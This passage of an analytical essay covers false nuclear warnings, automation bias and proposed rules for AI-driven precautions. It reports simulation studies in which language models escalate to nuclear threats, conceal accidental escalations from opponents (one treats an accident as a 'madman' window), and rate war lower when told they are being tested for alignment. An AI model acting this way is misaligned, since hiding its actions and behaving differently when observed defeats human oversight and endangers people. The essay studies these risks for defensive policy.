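| 2 | A moves bombers to civilian airfields and sends submarines to sea | 2.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 | B's system detects the dispersal, and B moves its mobile missiles out of their bases | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 4 | A's system detects the missiles moving, and A puts command aircraft in the air | 38% | 2.0% |
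| 5 | B's system detects the command aircraft | 38% | 29% |
| 6 | A sensor in A falsely reports a missile launch | 98% | 29% |

On the first day, A's system treats the three reports as independent and multiplies the odds of an attack by 30. All three came from one message. If the system had counted them as one report, it would have multiplied the odds by about 3, the estimate would have stayed at 0.3 percent, and A would not have dispersed its bombers.

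From the third day, each system multiplies the odds of an attack by 20 whenever it detects a major precaution, on the assumption that such a precaution is 20 times as likely if an attack is coming. That might be reasonable for an unprovoked precaution, but B moved its missiles because A had moved its bombers. Suppose B would do this nine times in ten if it planned an attack and six times in ten if it was only frightened. The odds should then rise by a factor of only 1.5, and A's estimate on the fourth day should be about 4 percent, not 38.

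To make that correction, A's system would need data on what A's own forces had done and what B could see of it. A system built to monitor foreign forces might not have access to its own country's orders, especially if they were secret.

On the sixth day, A receives the false sensor report. Such a report is 100 times as likely during a real attack as when there is none. In calm conditions, it would have raised A's estimate from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. After five days of mutual alerting, it raises the estimate to 98 percent, above the 95 percent that the earlier illustrative rule required for launching missiles. A second sensor that detects nothing could bring the estimate back down to 38 percent, if that result is 100 times as likely when there is no attack. This is still far above the original 0.1 percent, because the second sensor can show that no missile is on its way but not that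 B has no plans to fire one.

People could stop this process at several points. The precautions take days, so the two governments have much longer to talk than anyone had in June 1980. A's officers could ask why the three reports use such similar wording. They could also wait for stronger evidence before responding to an unusual alert, as Perroots did during Able Archer. The advisory board thought the officers at the time had acted correctly "out of instinct, not informed guidance". But a good AI system would have given Perroots more information about the Soviet preparations, and he was later unsure what he would have advised if he had known more.

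### How far do people defer to automated advice?

Much depends on whether officers would accept an AI assessment they ought to question. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for relying too heavily on a machine, and "algorithm aversion" for rejecting good advice because it comes from one.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to tell friendly military aircraft from enemy ones by features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

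Participants changed their first answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. About half of the advice would have agreed with that answer, so they may have switched nearly half the time when it disagreed. People with a little knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 25 percent chance of switching, compared with 20 percent for those with the least and 16 percent for those with the most. Describing the algorithm as extensively tested, rather than still in testing, raised the rate of switching by only about 2 percentage points.

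Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public.

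The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would be a serious problem for a warning system, but that figure is probably too high. It is meant to cover only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the participant, yet the cadets' results include 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which cadets received any AI advice. Many of the rounds counted as rejections may therefore be ones in which the cadet was already right and had no reason to change.

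These results are mildly reassuring about trained officers, but an aircraft identification is easier to check than a forecast. A cadet could compare the picture with a guide, whereas an officer who reads that an adversary is likely to attack next week has no picture to compare. Kahn and colleagues also note that their experiment could not test whether people fail to act when a system gives no alert. An officer who trusts the lack of an alert might leave bombers on the ground during a real attack.

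Accurate systems may make the problem worse. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was consistently very accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If an AI warning system had been right for years, operators might find it harder to doubt a false warning.

Fatal accidents have happened both when crews relied on automated systems and when they overruled them. In 2003, automated errors and a habit of relying on default settings contributed to two accidents with Patriot air defence missiles that killed three people. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the ship's correct computer identification. Agahi warned against acting on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them, citing the strike of 28 February 2026 on a school in Minab, Iran, which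 killed more than 150 people.

SAC's engine starts in June 1980 suggest that precautions may depend more on an organization's rules than on what its officers believe. If the rules require crews to disperse when an AI forecast reaches a certain level, a sceptical officer may have no authority to wait. Kahn and colleagues raise the same concern about procedures that direct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies.

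### Could AI prevent false warnings?

An automated check might have caught some of the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile, according to Agahi. Such software might have identified the falling rocket body of October 1979. AI could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect unusual readings from a faulty sensor.

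A simple program without AI could have detected the circuit failure of June 1980 by comparing NORAD's messages with the direct sensor displays. AI would be more useful with hundreds of satellites and no single obvious comparison to make.

A quick check could replace some precautions. If software had shown SAC's controller within five seconds that no sensor data supported the missile warning, the bomber crews could have left their engines off. Reliable long-range forecasts would let commanders keep forces at lower readiness in normal times or raise readiness slowly through routine steps.

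Faster checks could be valuable. In the model that Barrett and his co-authors used, if AI cut the average time to resolve a warning from 3.5 minutes to one, the share of submarine-missile warnings still unresolved at the deadline would fall from about 40 percent to about 4 percent.

A filter that removes false warnings can also remove a true one. Comparing a launch with known missiles works less well when the missile is a new type. GAO reports that current satellites have trouble detecting and tracking some hypersonic weapons. An adversary could also try to deceive the software, and SIPRI warns that attacks on machine-learning systems could cause critical errors in threat assessment.

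Commanders might also use the time they gain to act sooner. SIPRI expects faster AI-supported warfare to shorten the time for decisions and make overreaction more likely. In the same model, if AI resolved warnings in an average of one minute but leaders allowed only one minute to decide, about 37 percent of warnings would still be unresolved when that minute ended, almost as many as before.

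## Do language models recommend precautions that escalate?

No known study has directly tested whether a language model would recommend a precautionary action on an unconfirmed warning, or whether it would account for how an adversary might interpret that action. Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and they could write a summary or recommendation that leads a commander to raise an alert. Researchers have tested how far they escalate in simulated crises. The models often make threats and shows of force, and adding or changing a sentence or two in their instructions can change their choices considerably. But the simulations almost never include a way to protect forces without also threatening someone.

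### The first simulations

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0, in a simulation of eight countries over 14 days. In each run, one model played all eight countries, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiations to nuclear attack. Each model played ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

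*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which reused the design of an earlier study, reports that every model in that study escalated at first and was prone to building up arms. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common, and that violent or nuclear ones were rare outliers. The arms build-ups come closest to a precaution, since a country may buy weapons purely for protection. However, the escalation score depended only on the action, so a defensive build-up counted the same as an aggressive one.

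Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, says the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, say only that the models "can be more aggressive" and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. The milder description is safer because it uses Lamparth and colleagues' own words.

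### Threats without alerts

Payne's study contains the most detailed record of how newer models behave in a simulated nuclear crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move and announced its intended action. It then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

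The menu had 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Those in the middle included holding large military exercises, announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", and moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. At least one side went as far as the nuclear announcement in every game, and both did in 20 of the 21.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) publicized that last result. Payne also reports that 95 percent of games included a tactical nuclear strike, though the matching figures are a coincidence. A game counts toward the second figure if it includes even one strike. According to *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique of the study, even the most aggressive model chose a tactical strike or something more severe in at most 11 percent of its moves.

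These figures are weak evidence about precautions. Payne lists "alerts" as an example of nuclear signalling, but none of the 30 actions is an alert, and none moves bombers or command aircraft out of danger. On each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory. A model could therefore gain territory by moving nuclear weapons forward, but it had no action available that would only protect its forces.

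Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear-level moves for which Payne could track the response. Most of these moves were signals or threats rather than strikes. Payne gives no comparable figure for milder moves, and opponents might have backed down just as rarely after sanctions or an exercise. The low rate therefore doesn't show that nuclear-level moves provoke more than they deter.

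The models also rarely stood down. They returned all their forces to their pre-crisis positions in about 7 percent of moves, and never chose any of the eight available concessions. A model that advised a commander in the same way might be slow to recommend ending a precaution after a false warning. But in the game, standing down could mean losing territory, whereas SAC lost nothing by shutting off its engines once it knew the warning was false.

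### When a move went further than intended

Payne's simulator sometimes replaced a nuclear-level move with a move one to three steps more severe. The chance of such an accident was 5, 10 or 15 percent, depending on the assessed risk of miscalculation. The simulator told the side that made the move about the accident but showed the opponent only the result. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

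According to the critique, accidents could only make moves more aggressive, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. This is a good reason not to use those two wars as evidence of what GPT-5.2 would choose. The accidents are still useful for studying precautions, because precautions can also go further than intended, as Blue Eagle's take-off did.

No model told its opponent about an accident, although the prompts raised the possibility. GPT-5.2 wrote that one accident had given it a "madman" window, because the opponent might now think it unpredictable. Silence made sense under the rules because the more severe move could gain territory, and explaining it might have weakened its effect. A government that had started its bombers because of a computer fault would have much more to gain from an explanation its opponent believed.

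Payne concludes that opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate aggression, but supports this with only two quotations. In one, Gemini writes that Claude has gone beyond its stated intent in "four of the last five turns". Even at the highest accident rate, only about two in 1,000 five-turn stretches would contain four or more accidents. Claude also went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more severe actions. Most of the moves Gemini described were therefore probably deliberate, as Gemini concluded.

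The opponents could not tell an accident from a choice, so it would be fairer to test whether they gave accidents roughly the right probability. Payne's prompts asked them to predict the next move and judge the other side's credibility, but not to estimate the chance that the last move had been an accident.

### A warning that the models could not check

One of Payne's scenarios resembles an unconfirmed warning. In its prompt, intelligence agencies have "credible evidence" of an imminent nuclear attack, and the side that strikes first will probably survive. Both sides appear to have received the same text. If so, both warnings were false at the start, because neither opponent had yet made a move.

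The prompt reported the warning with "high confidence" and said that failing to act first meant certain destruction. The only hint of doubt was in a separate briefing, which told one of the two countries that its intelligence about the opponent had "significant gaps".

In one game, Claude considered how a precaution might look to the other side, which is the clearest evidence in the study that a model can do so. It first returned its forces to their starting positions, writing that acting on flawed intelligence "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". On the fourth turn, it suggested that both sides might be "misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and again chose to de-escalate.

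Recognizing the danger did not always lead to restraint. In a different scenario, Claude described an "extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" and then chose a campaign of several nuclear strikes, on the grounds that backing down would look weak. Gemini took the first-strike warning much more literally, and in one game launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. It treated GPT-5.2's repeated warnings as cover for a strike. But it also recorded that GPT-5.2 had been escalating its actual use of nuclear weapons, so it had not misread a harmless precaution.

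These quotations come from individual games, and Payne does not report how often the models questioned the warning.

### Can instructions make a model more careful?

Elbaum and Panter tested whether adding a few words to a model's instructions could reduce escalation in the game Rivera and colleagues had designed. They used a small model, Mistral-7B, and ran the neutral scenario ten times with each set of instructions. One set included a reminder that adversaries might misinterpret the model's actions and see offensive capabilities as threatening.

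| Added instruction | Average escalation score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Reminder of how adversaries might react | About 5.9 | −8% |
| Plan how to balance objectives against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | −28% |
| Think through de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | −57% |

The reminder about misinterpretation had the smallest effect, which could be due to chance with so few runs. Asking the model to work through the problem before acting had a larger effect. The de-escalation instruction also cut posturing by over 40 percent. But Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they did not measure whether countries achieved their objectives, so a model that left its bombers exposed could have scored very well. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one scenario is limited evidence for that conclusion.

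Asking a model to reason more can also make it more likely to recommend a strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed country on whether to destroy an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs. Adding an instruction to write all its analysis in English raised this to 93 percent, while the same instruction for Japanese produced 37 percent. Elbaum and Panter's instructions may have worked because they told the model what to think about, not simply because it thought for longer.

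Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answer. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. A model that recommends only cautious steps in a safety test might therefore give less cautious advice in a command post.

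Deadlines may also lead models to escalate further, which is worrying because every missile warning comes with one. In Payne's games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's most severe action was typically to move tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities or giving a final nuclear warning. But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, several of which threatened the country's survival, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

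Jensen and colleagues tested this kind of framing more systematically, with eight models and 76 escalation scenarios. The models could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear force ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM. For three of the eight models, this share rose when the prompt said that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a possible nuclear strike.

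The models also gave inconsistent answers when only the order of the options changed. They gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. A duty officer who asked such a system twice whether to raise an alert might get contradictory answers.

### Does communication help?

Two models may be less likely to fight if they can send each other messages. In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), each model chose in every round between attacking and doing nothing. War broke out in 65 percent of games without messages and 42.5 percent with them. This is the best evidence that messages reduce fighting, but it does not show that reassurance works.

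Nearly all the wars began in the first round, before either side had read a message from the other. The improvement must therefore have come mostly from expecting to communicate, not from the messages themselves. The rules also made a successful surprise attack better than peace, which Schelling's basic model does not. Some language models justified attacking first as a precaution, but the rules gave them a reason to attack even if they expected no attack from the other side.

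### What the simulations leave out

| Study | Models and amount of data | Choices short of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | 5 models, 10 runs per scenario | Various, including military posturing |
| Elbaum and Panter | 1 model, 10 runs per setting | Same menu |
| Payne | 3 models, 21 games | Exercises, nuclear threats, moving weapons forward |
| Jensen and colleagues | 8 models, about 380,000 answers, including other nuclear topics | Threats of conventional or nuclear force |
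| Touchent | 9 models, 30 runs per condition | Diplomatic and economic pressure, openly arming nuclear weapons |
| Chupilkin, repeated game | 4 models, 320 games | Doing nothing |
| Chupilkin, willingness to start a war | 20 models, 12,800 ratings | None; only a rating from 0 to 100 |

A fixed list of answers makes responses easy to count, but it can cause a cautious judgement to be recorded as a threat or inaction. Most of these studies offer no suitable answer for an officer who would start the bombers' engines and wait. Jensen and colleagues recognized the general problem and repeated some of their questions with a "None of the above" option.

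The scenarios are also simplified. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that abstract crises offer little insight into real escalation, and favours detailed scenarios based on military doctrine and human exercises. Using real countries can also affect what models recommend. In Jensen and colleagues' study, seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when advising North Korea.

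Results also go out of date quickly. The 20 models in Chupilkin's September study included none of the three that Payne had tested seven months earlier. Newer models might be more careful, but nobody can assume they are. None of these studies gave the advice to military officials, so they cannot show whether officials would follow it.

### The experiment that would answer the question

A direct test could use a scenario based on the false warning of 3 June 1980, with the model advising a duty officer whose screen shows 200 approaching missiles. The model could recommend checking another display, calling crews to their aircraft, starting engines, taxiing, taking off, launching a command aircraft or contacting the adversary. The options would also include threats and missile launches, so that researchers could see whether models recommend protective measures when those are available.

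Researchers would vary four details independently:

- whether the prompt calls the warning unconfirmed
- whether a second sensor agrees with it
- whether the two countries are already in a crisis
- whether the prompt describes what the adversary could detect

The last of these would show whether models take an adversary's view into account. If models recommended a take-off in 30 percent of cases without that description and 20 percent with it, researchers would need about 290 answers of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They could use the same 580 answers to test all four details, with about 36 for each of the 16 combinations. They should also vary the wording and circumstances, because repeated answers to one scenario reveal little about others.

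Some of the warnings in the test should be true. Otherwise, a model that always advised waiting would look perfect, even though following its advice in a real attack would mean losing the bombers. Researchers should also run the test both with and without telling the model that it is being tested.

In a second stage, other models and experienced officers would play the adversary. They would see only what an adversary might detect, such as a burst of radio traffic or aircraft leaving a base, and would estimate the chance of an attack before choosing a response. The first side would then see that response. Researchers could count how often a false warning led to alerts on both sides, and how often the first side mistook the adversary's alert for confirmation of the original warning.

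A final comparison would give the same warnings to a group of duty officers, half of whom would also receive a model's advice. Officers have spent years following alert procedures, and that experience may influence their responses as much as the advice does. Students would be easier to recruit but lack this experience. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) took its human decisions from simulations in American university courses.

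## How can precautions be made less provocative?

After the false warnings of 1979 and 1980, the Pentagon made it harder for a single faulty display to trigger aircraft movements. Commanders could still take precautions before a warning was confirmed, but they usually had to compare more data first, and they needed a senior officer's judgement before taking more serious steps. Some of these changes added only a few seconds. Similar rules could be used for warnings from AI systems.

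### What the Pentagon changed

The first changes followed the November 1979 false alarm. In the report that Odom forwarded, Brown told Carter that nobody could now connect the test computer to the main warning system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned.

Brown's staff also reviewed the rules for launching fighters and command aircraft, but the results are not public. Stricter rules could help explain why no fighters flew in June 1980, but so could the fact that NORAD's own screens were clear.

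SAC seems to have changed its rule only after the second alarm that June. Hart and Goldwater reported that its duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data "under most conditions", instead of calling out crews on any indication of attack. They described this as an interim change.

The command posts kept voice circuits open after 3 June, but this alone did not stop SAC's crews from starting their engines on 6 June, most likely because the duty officer's instructions required him to act regardless of what he heard on the line.

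Another rule required NORAD's commander to determine that the United States was "under attack" before anyone went beyond basic precautionary measures, according to the National Security Archive. It is unclear which measures counted as basic. Starting engines presumably did, but launching a command aircraft may not have, in which case the rule would have kept Blue Eagle on the ground on 3 June.

Most of the other repairs were technical. The General Accounting Office described a separate site for testing software and new formats for the messages used to check NORAD's lines. These repairs make false warnings less likely but include no instructions for how officers should respond to one.

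Bruce Blair, whom the National Security Archive cites, wrote in the early 1990s that warning systems kept failing after 1980 without triggering alert measures. This is the best available evidence that the new rules worked, but it is one analyst's statement, and SAC might have called crews to their aircraft without outsiders hearing about it.

### Bombers since 1991

President George H. W. Bush ended the bombers' ground alert in September 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up. American bombers no longer carry nuclear weapons from day to day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Strategic Bombers* (2026). Nuclear-armed bombers therefore cannot be on the runway within minutes of a false missile warning, as they were in 1961. Crews could still take off to save their aircraft, but loading weapons first would take far longer than a missile's flight.

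Ending the alert also made a different precaution, arming the bombers, more conspicuous. In a crisis, the Air Force would have to take nuclear weapons out of storage and load them, which looks much more like preparation for attack than starting an engine does. When SAC kept its bombers armed and ready at all times, an observer saw high readiness but no sudden increase. The change made false warnings that last minutes less dangerous, but it may have made long-range forecasts of attack more dangerous.

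Proposals to restore the bomber alert have not gone beyond preparation and study. The War Zone, a defence news site, reported that the Air Force was preparing for an order to restore it when General David Goldfein was chief of staff, but nobody had given one. In its defence act for fiscal year 2022, Congress asked for a study of the costs and effects of putting bombers back on alert if the country had no land-based missiles. In 2023 a congressional commission on strategic posture recommended planning for some future bombers to be on continuous alert. The Congressional Research Service dropped the subject from its list of issues for Congress in July 2026, possibly just to make room for newer ones.

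The Air Force is meanwhile expanding what its bombers could do if ordered, without raising their day-to-day readiness. The New START treaty, which limited US and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The Air Force has since said it could restore nuclear capability to the 30 B-52s that now carry only conventional weapons, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. It also plans new nuclear storage at five bomber bases.

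A permanent alert would be hard to sustain with the present fleet. General Stephen Davis, who commands the bombers and land-based missiles, told senators in April 2026 that only 53 percent of B-52s were available, a ten-year high. Davis (2026) also reported in *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* that mechanics had spent 13,800 hours in a year taking parts from some B-52s to repair others. If the same rate of availability applies to the 46 nuclear-capable B-52s, about 24 are usable at any time. Keeping a third of the 46 on alert, the share Strategic Air Command reached in 1960, would require 15 of the usable bombers.

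### Match each step to the evidence

SAC's old rule allowed one display to trigger the same response whatever the other displays showed. A better rule would allow more conspicuous steps only as the evidence improved. This is one possible version for a missile warning:

| Evidence | Steps allowed | When they end |
|---|---|---|
| One display reports missiles | Calling the other command posts and checking the direct sensor data | When the check is complete |
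| One type of sensor reports missiles, or sensors have stopped reporting | Sending crews to their aircraft | After five minutes, unless an officer renews the order |
| Two types of sensor agree | Starting engines and taxiing | After five minutes, unless an officer renews the order |
| NORAD's commander judges that an attack is under way | Taking off | When commanders recall the aircraft |

Each check takes time, but the delay from the first one does very little harm. In the illustrative values used earlier, losing the forces on the ground counts as a loss of 1, a needless engine start counts as 0.00001, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000. If a 20-second check gives up 2 percent of the protection that acting at once would provide, the average loss from waiting is 0.0000002. If the check catches nine in ten false warnings, it prevents an average loss of about 0.000009, which is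 45 times as large, even if a needless start carries no risk of provoking anyone.

If needless starts carried no risk of provocation, the same check would be worthwhile only until the chance of attack passed about 1 in 2,200. A 1 in 100,000 chance that each needless start leads to war raises that threshold to about 1 in 100. SAC may have been thinking of such cases when it required the comparison only under most conditions.

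An empty sensor display can also mean either that the sensors are working and detect no missiles, or that an attacker may have destroyed them. In the table, silent sensors are therefore a reason to send crews to their aircraft. General Power might have done this in 1961 instead of sending the bombers to the runway.

Waiting for two types of sensor to agree and for NORAD's commander to give an assessment poses the greatest risk to command aircraft, because a submarine-launched missile might reach Washington first. One solution is to let command aircraft take off on less evidence than bombers, since they are few and carry no bombs. But a presidential command post in the air can look like preparation for a long war, so this exception is safest if such flights are already common.

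### Prefer steps that are hard to see and easy to reverse

Commanders can do much to prepare their forces with few visible signs. They can test communications, bring staff in, or send crews to their aircraft but keep the engines off. They can also give orders by landline, which is harder to intercept than radio.

Quiet precautions save less time than visible ones, and the difference may matter in a real attack. They can also backfire if an adversary detects some of them. An adversary that notices crews moving under radio silence, for example, may wonder why the movement was hidden.

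Frequent practice can also make a precaution less alarming. The Air Force has used more airfields since 2020, including civilian ones, so moving bombers to an unfamiliar base is less rare than it was. An adversary who sees this every month has less reason to take it as a sign of attack.

However, the Air Force also wants people to notice its bombers. The Congressional Research Service quotes American nuclear policy reviews that describe bombers as valuable because they are visible and can signal resolve in a crisis. Davis told the senators that "dynamic and unpredictable deployments" had reassured allies and made adversaries hesitate. A government that moves bombers as a threat cannot easily persuade an adversary that the next movement is purely protective. It could reserve some kinds of movement for signalling and others for protection, but it would be less free to use either by surprise.

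A precautionary step is easy to reverse only if the force is about as ready afterwards as it was before. Recalled bombers are less ready than they were, as Schelling pointed out, and dispersed ones may be far from their maintenance staff.

### Let precautions lapse, and tie them to the threat

According to the Department of Defense, NORAD dismissed the false displays of 6 June 1980 within a few minutes, but SAC did not end its alert until 17 minutes after the first one. Without automatic expiry, an officer who ends a precaution must take responsibility for the possibility that the attack is real. If the order expired automatically, someone would instead have to give a reason to continue it.

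A precaution that ends automatically can end too soon. On 3 June the first false missiles disappeared and others then appeared, so crews following a strict rule might have left their aircraft and run back minutes later, and an observer would have seen two alerts instead of one. An attacker might also try to send a false all-clear. SAC took a sensible middle course on both days by shutting down the engines but keeping the crews aboard. The visible part of a precaution can end first, while the less visible part continues until officers know what caused the warning.

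Precautions should also depend on the suspected threat. The conference that launched Blue Eagle could have alerted the crew without also authorizing a take-off.

Linking an aircraft's takeoff to the start of a conference does have advantages, because everyone on the call hears the signal at once and nobody has to send another order over lines that may soon stop working. The Pacific Command could have kept most of the speed by having its crew start the engines when the conference began, then wait a set time for NORAD's judgement. The crew would take off if the line went dead during a suspected attack, or shut down the engines if NORAD reported no threat.

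### When should a government tell its adversary?

In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if there were signs of interference with those systems, when such events could create a risk of nuclear war. The falling rocket body of October 1979 was such an object. The circuit failure of June 1980 fits the wording poorly, because no sensor had detected anything and nobody had interfered with the system. The agreement also did not require either side to explain its own precautions.

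A state could promptly tell its adversary that a false or doubtful warning had caused the movement. The message would be embarrassing to send and hard to believe, and it could undermine quiet precautions by drawing attention to a movement the adversary had not noticed.

Whether it is better to explain a precaution or say nothing depends on how likely the adversary is to notice it. As an illustration, an unexplained precaution might have a 10 percent chance of causing a counter-alert if the adversary sees it, and an explanation might cut that to 1 percent.

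| Precaution | Chance the adversary notices | Chance of a counter-alert if nobody explains | Chance if the government explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting engines for ten minutes | 5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Dispersing bombers for two weeks | 80% | 8% | 1% |

With these numbers, explaining is safer than staying quiet if the chance that the precaution is noticed is above 10 percent. Brown's preference for little publicity in June 1980 is therefore easier to defend for the engine starts than for Blue Eagle, which flew for several hours. If explanations work less well than assumed, staying quiet is safer more often.

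Governments can avoid part of this conflict by explaining their procedures in advance. Military commands already do this for tests and exercises. Air Force Materiel Command announced that a missile test in May 2026 had been "scheduled years ago" and was not a response to world events. In October, US Strategic Command said much the same about Global Thunder, its annual nuclear exercise. The Russian state news outlet Vesti repeated that assurance to its audience in *Американские военные приступили к стратегическим учениям ядерной триады* (2026).

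A government can't know when a false warning will occur, but it could describe beforehand what its forces do when a warning is in doubt and roughly how long that response lasts. Officers could then send the adversary a short message referring to that procedure. The adversary would still need some evidence, such as seeing the engines stop at the time given in the message. However, an attacker could use the same description to disguise the start of a real attack.

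### Rules for provisional AI assessments

AI forecasts make these problems harder because they can prompt large, visible precautions days before any sensor could detect a missile. Three rules would reduce the danger.

Before officers take any visible step, they should have evidence that does not come from an AI system. A radar track on a direct display qualifies, as does an analyst's reading of the original intercept, but a second AI system's reading of the same intercept does not. In the earlier hypothetical scenario, an officer who traced the three reports of a fuel delivery to their source would have found that they all came from a single message, and would have left the bombers where they were.

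This rule may become difficult to follow as AI spreads through the warning system. If software filters the satellite data, sorts the intercepts and writes the summaries, AI may have processed all the evidence. Militaries would have to keep at least one simple route from the sensors to the command posts, like the direct displays in 1980. That costs money, and the simpler display will sometimes miss what the software finds. If an AI system correctly predicts an attack that no other evidence supports, the bombers will stay on the ground under this rule.

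A named person should authorize each visible precaution and record the reason, the evidence and the end time. Perroots showed in 1983 that an officer with discretion can stop a cycle of alerts.

The person who authorizes a precaution should not also run the AI system. Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the job of assessing an attack from the job of responding to it, because the two involve different considerations at a time of great pressure. For the same reason, an officer whose unit built or promoted a forecast should not authorize precautions based on it.

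In the earlier example, hourly assessments at 50 sites produced more than four false alarms a year. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time in Kahn and colleagues' experiment. At that rate, a named officer would approve a needless precaution about once every three years. If independent evidence also stopped nine in ten of the false alarms, this would fall to about once in 28 years. Needless precautions could be much more frequent in practice, because a forecast is harder to check than a picture of an aircraft and the same exercise might mislead both the officer and the second source.

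Finally, commanders should decide in advance which actions AI output alone may never trigger:

- starting engines across the bomber force, or launching any bomber or command aircraft
- taking nuclear weapons out of storage or loading them
- dispersing bombers, mobile missiles or submarines
- raising the alert level of nuclear forces
- grounding civil aircraft or sending people to shelters
- passing a warning to another command as confirmed

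AI output could still wake an officer, open a voice line, request another satellite pass or start a communications check. These steps are hard to see, and some help test the warning. The list would slow the response to a real attack, especially at night or when the responsible officer is hard to reach, so every post would need a deputy with the same authority.

### What do current policies cover?

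Governments' promises about AI and nuclear weapons mostly cover the use of the weapons and leave out the steps before it. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could still disperse every American bomber automatically without breaking that commitment, because dispersing bombers does not count as using nuclear weapons.

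American law has a similar gap. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. Its examples include the validation of orders and the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle does not cover starting engines or dispersing forces, because neither step carries out such a decision.

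The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review has broader wording, committing the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. That presumably covers an AI assessment that reaches the president, but it might not cover one that goes to a bomber commander, because he can protect his aircraft without asking the president. The review was still the most recent in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

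In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military uses of AI, but it set no rules for nuclear alerts. A year later it passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which called for human control and oversight of those systems. The second resolution comes closer to covering precautions, since on a broad reading it would apply to the software that issues warnings and the links that carry alert orders. But resolutions of this kind do not bind governments, and both the United States and Russia voted against the second one.

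The United States could extend its own policy by requiring a person to authorize any change in nuclear readiness prompted by an AI assessment. Other countries could not easily verify this, because a bomber looks the same whether a person or a program sent it. But the requirement would give an American duty officer who doubted the assessment the authority to keep the bombers where they were.
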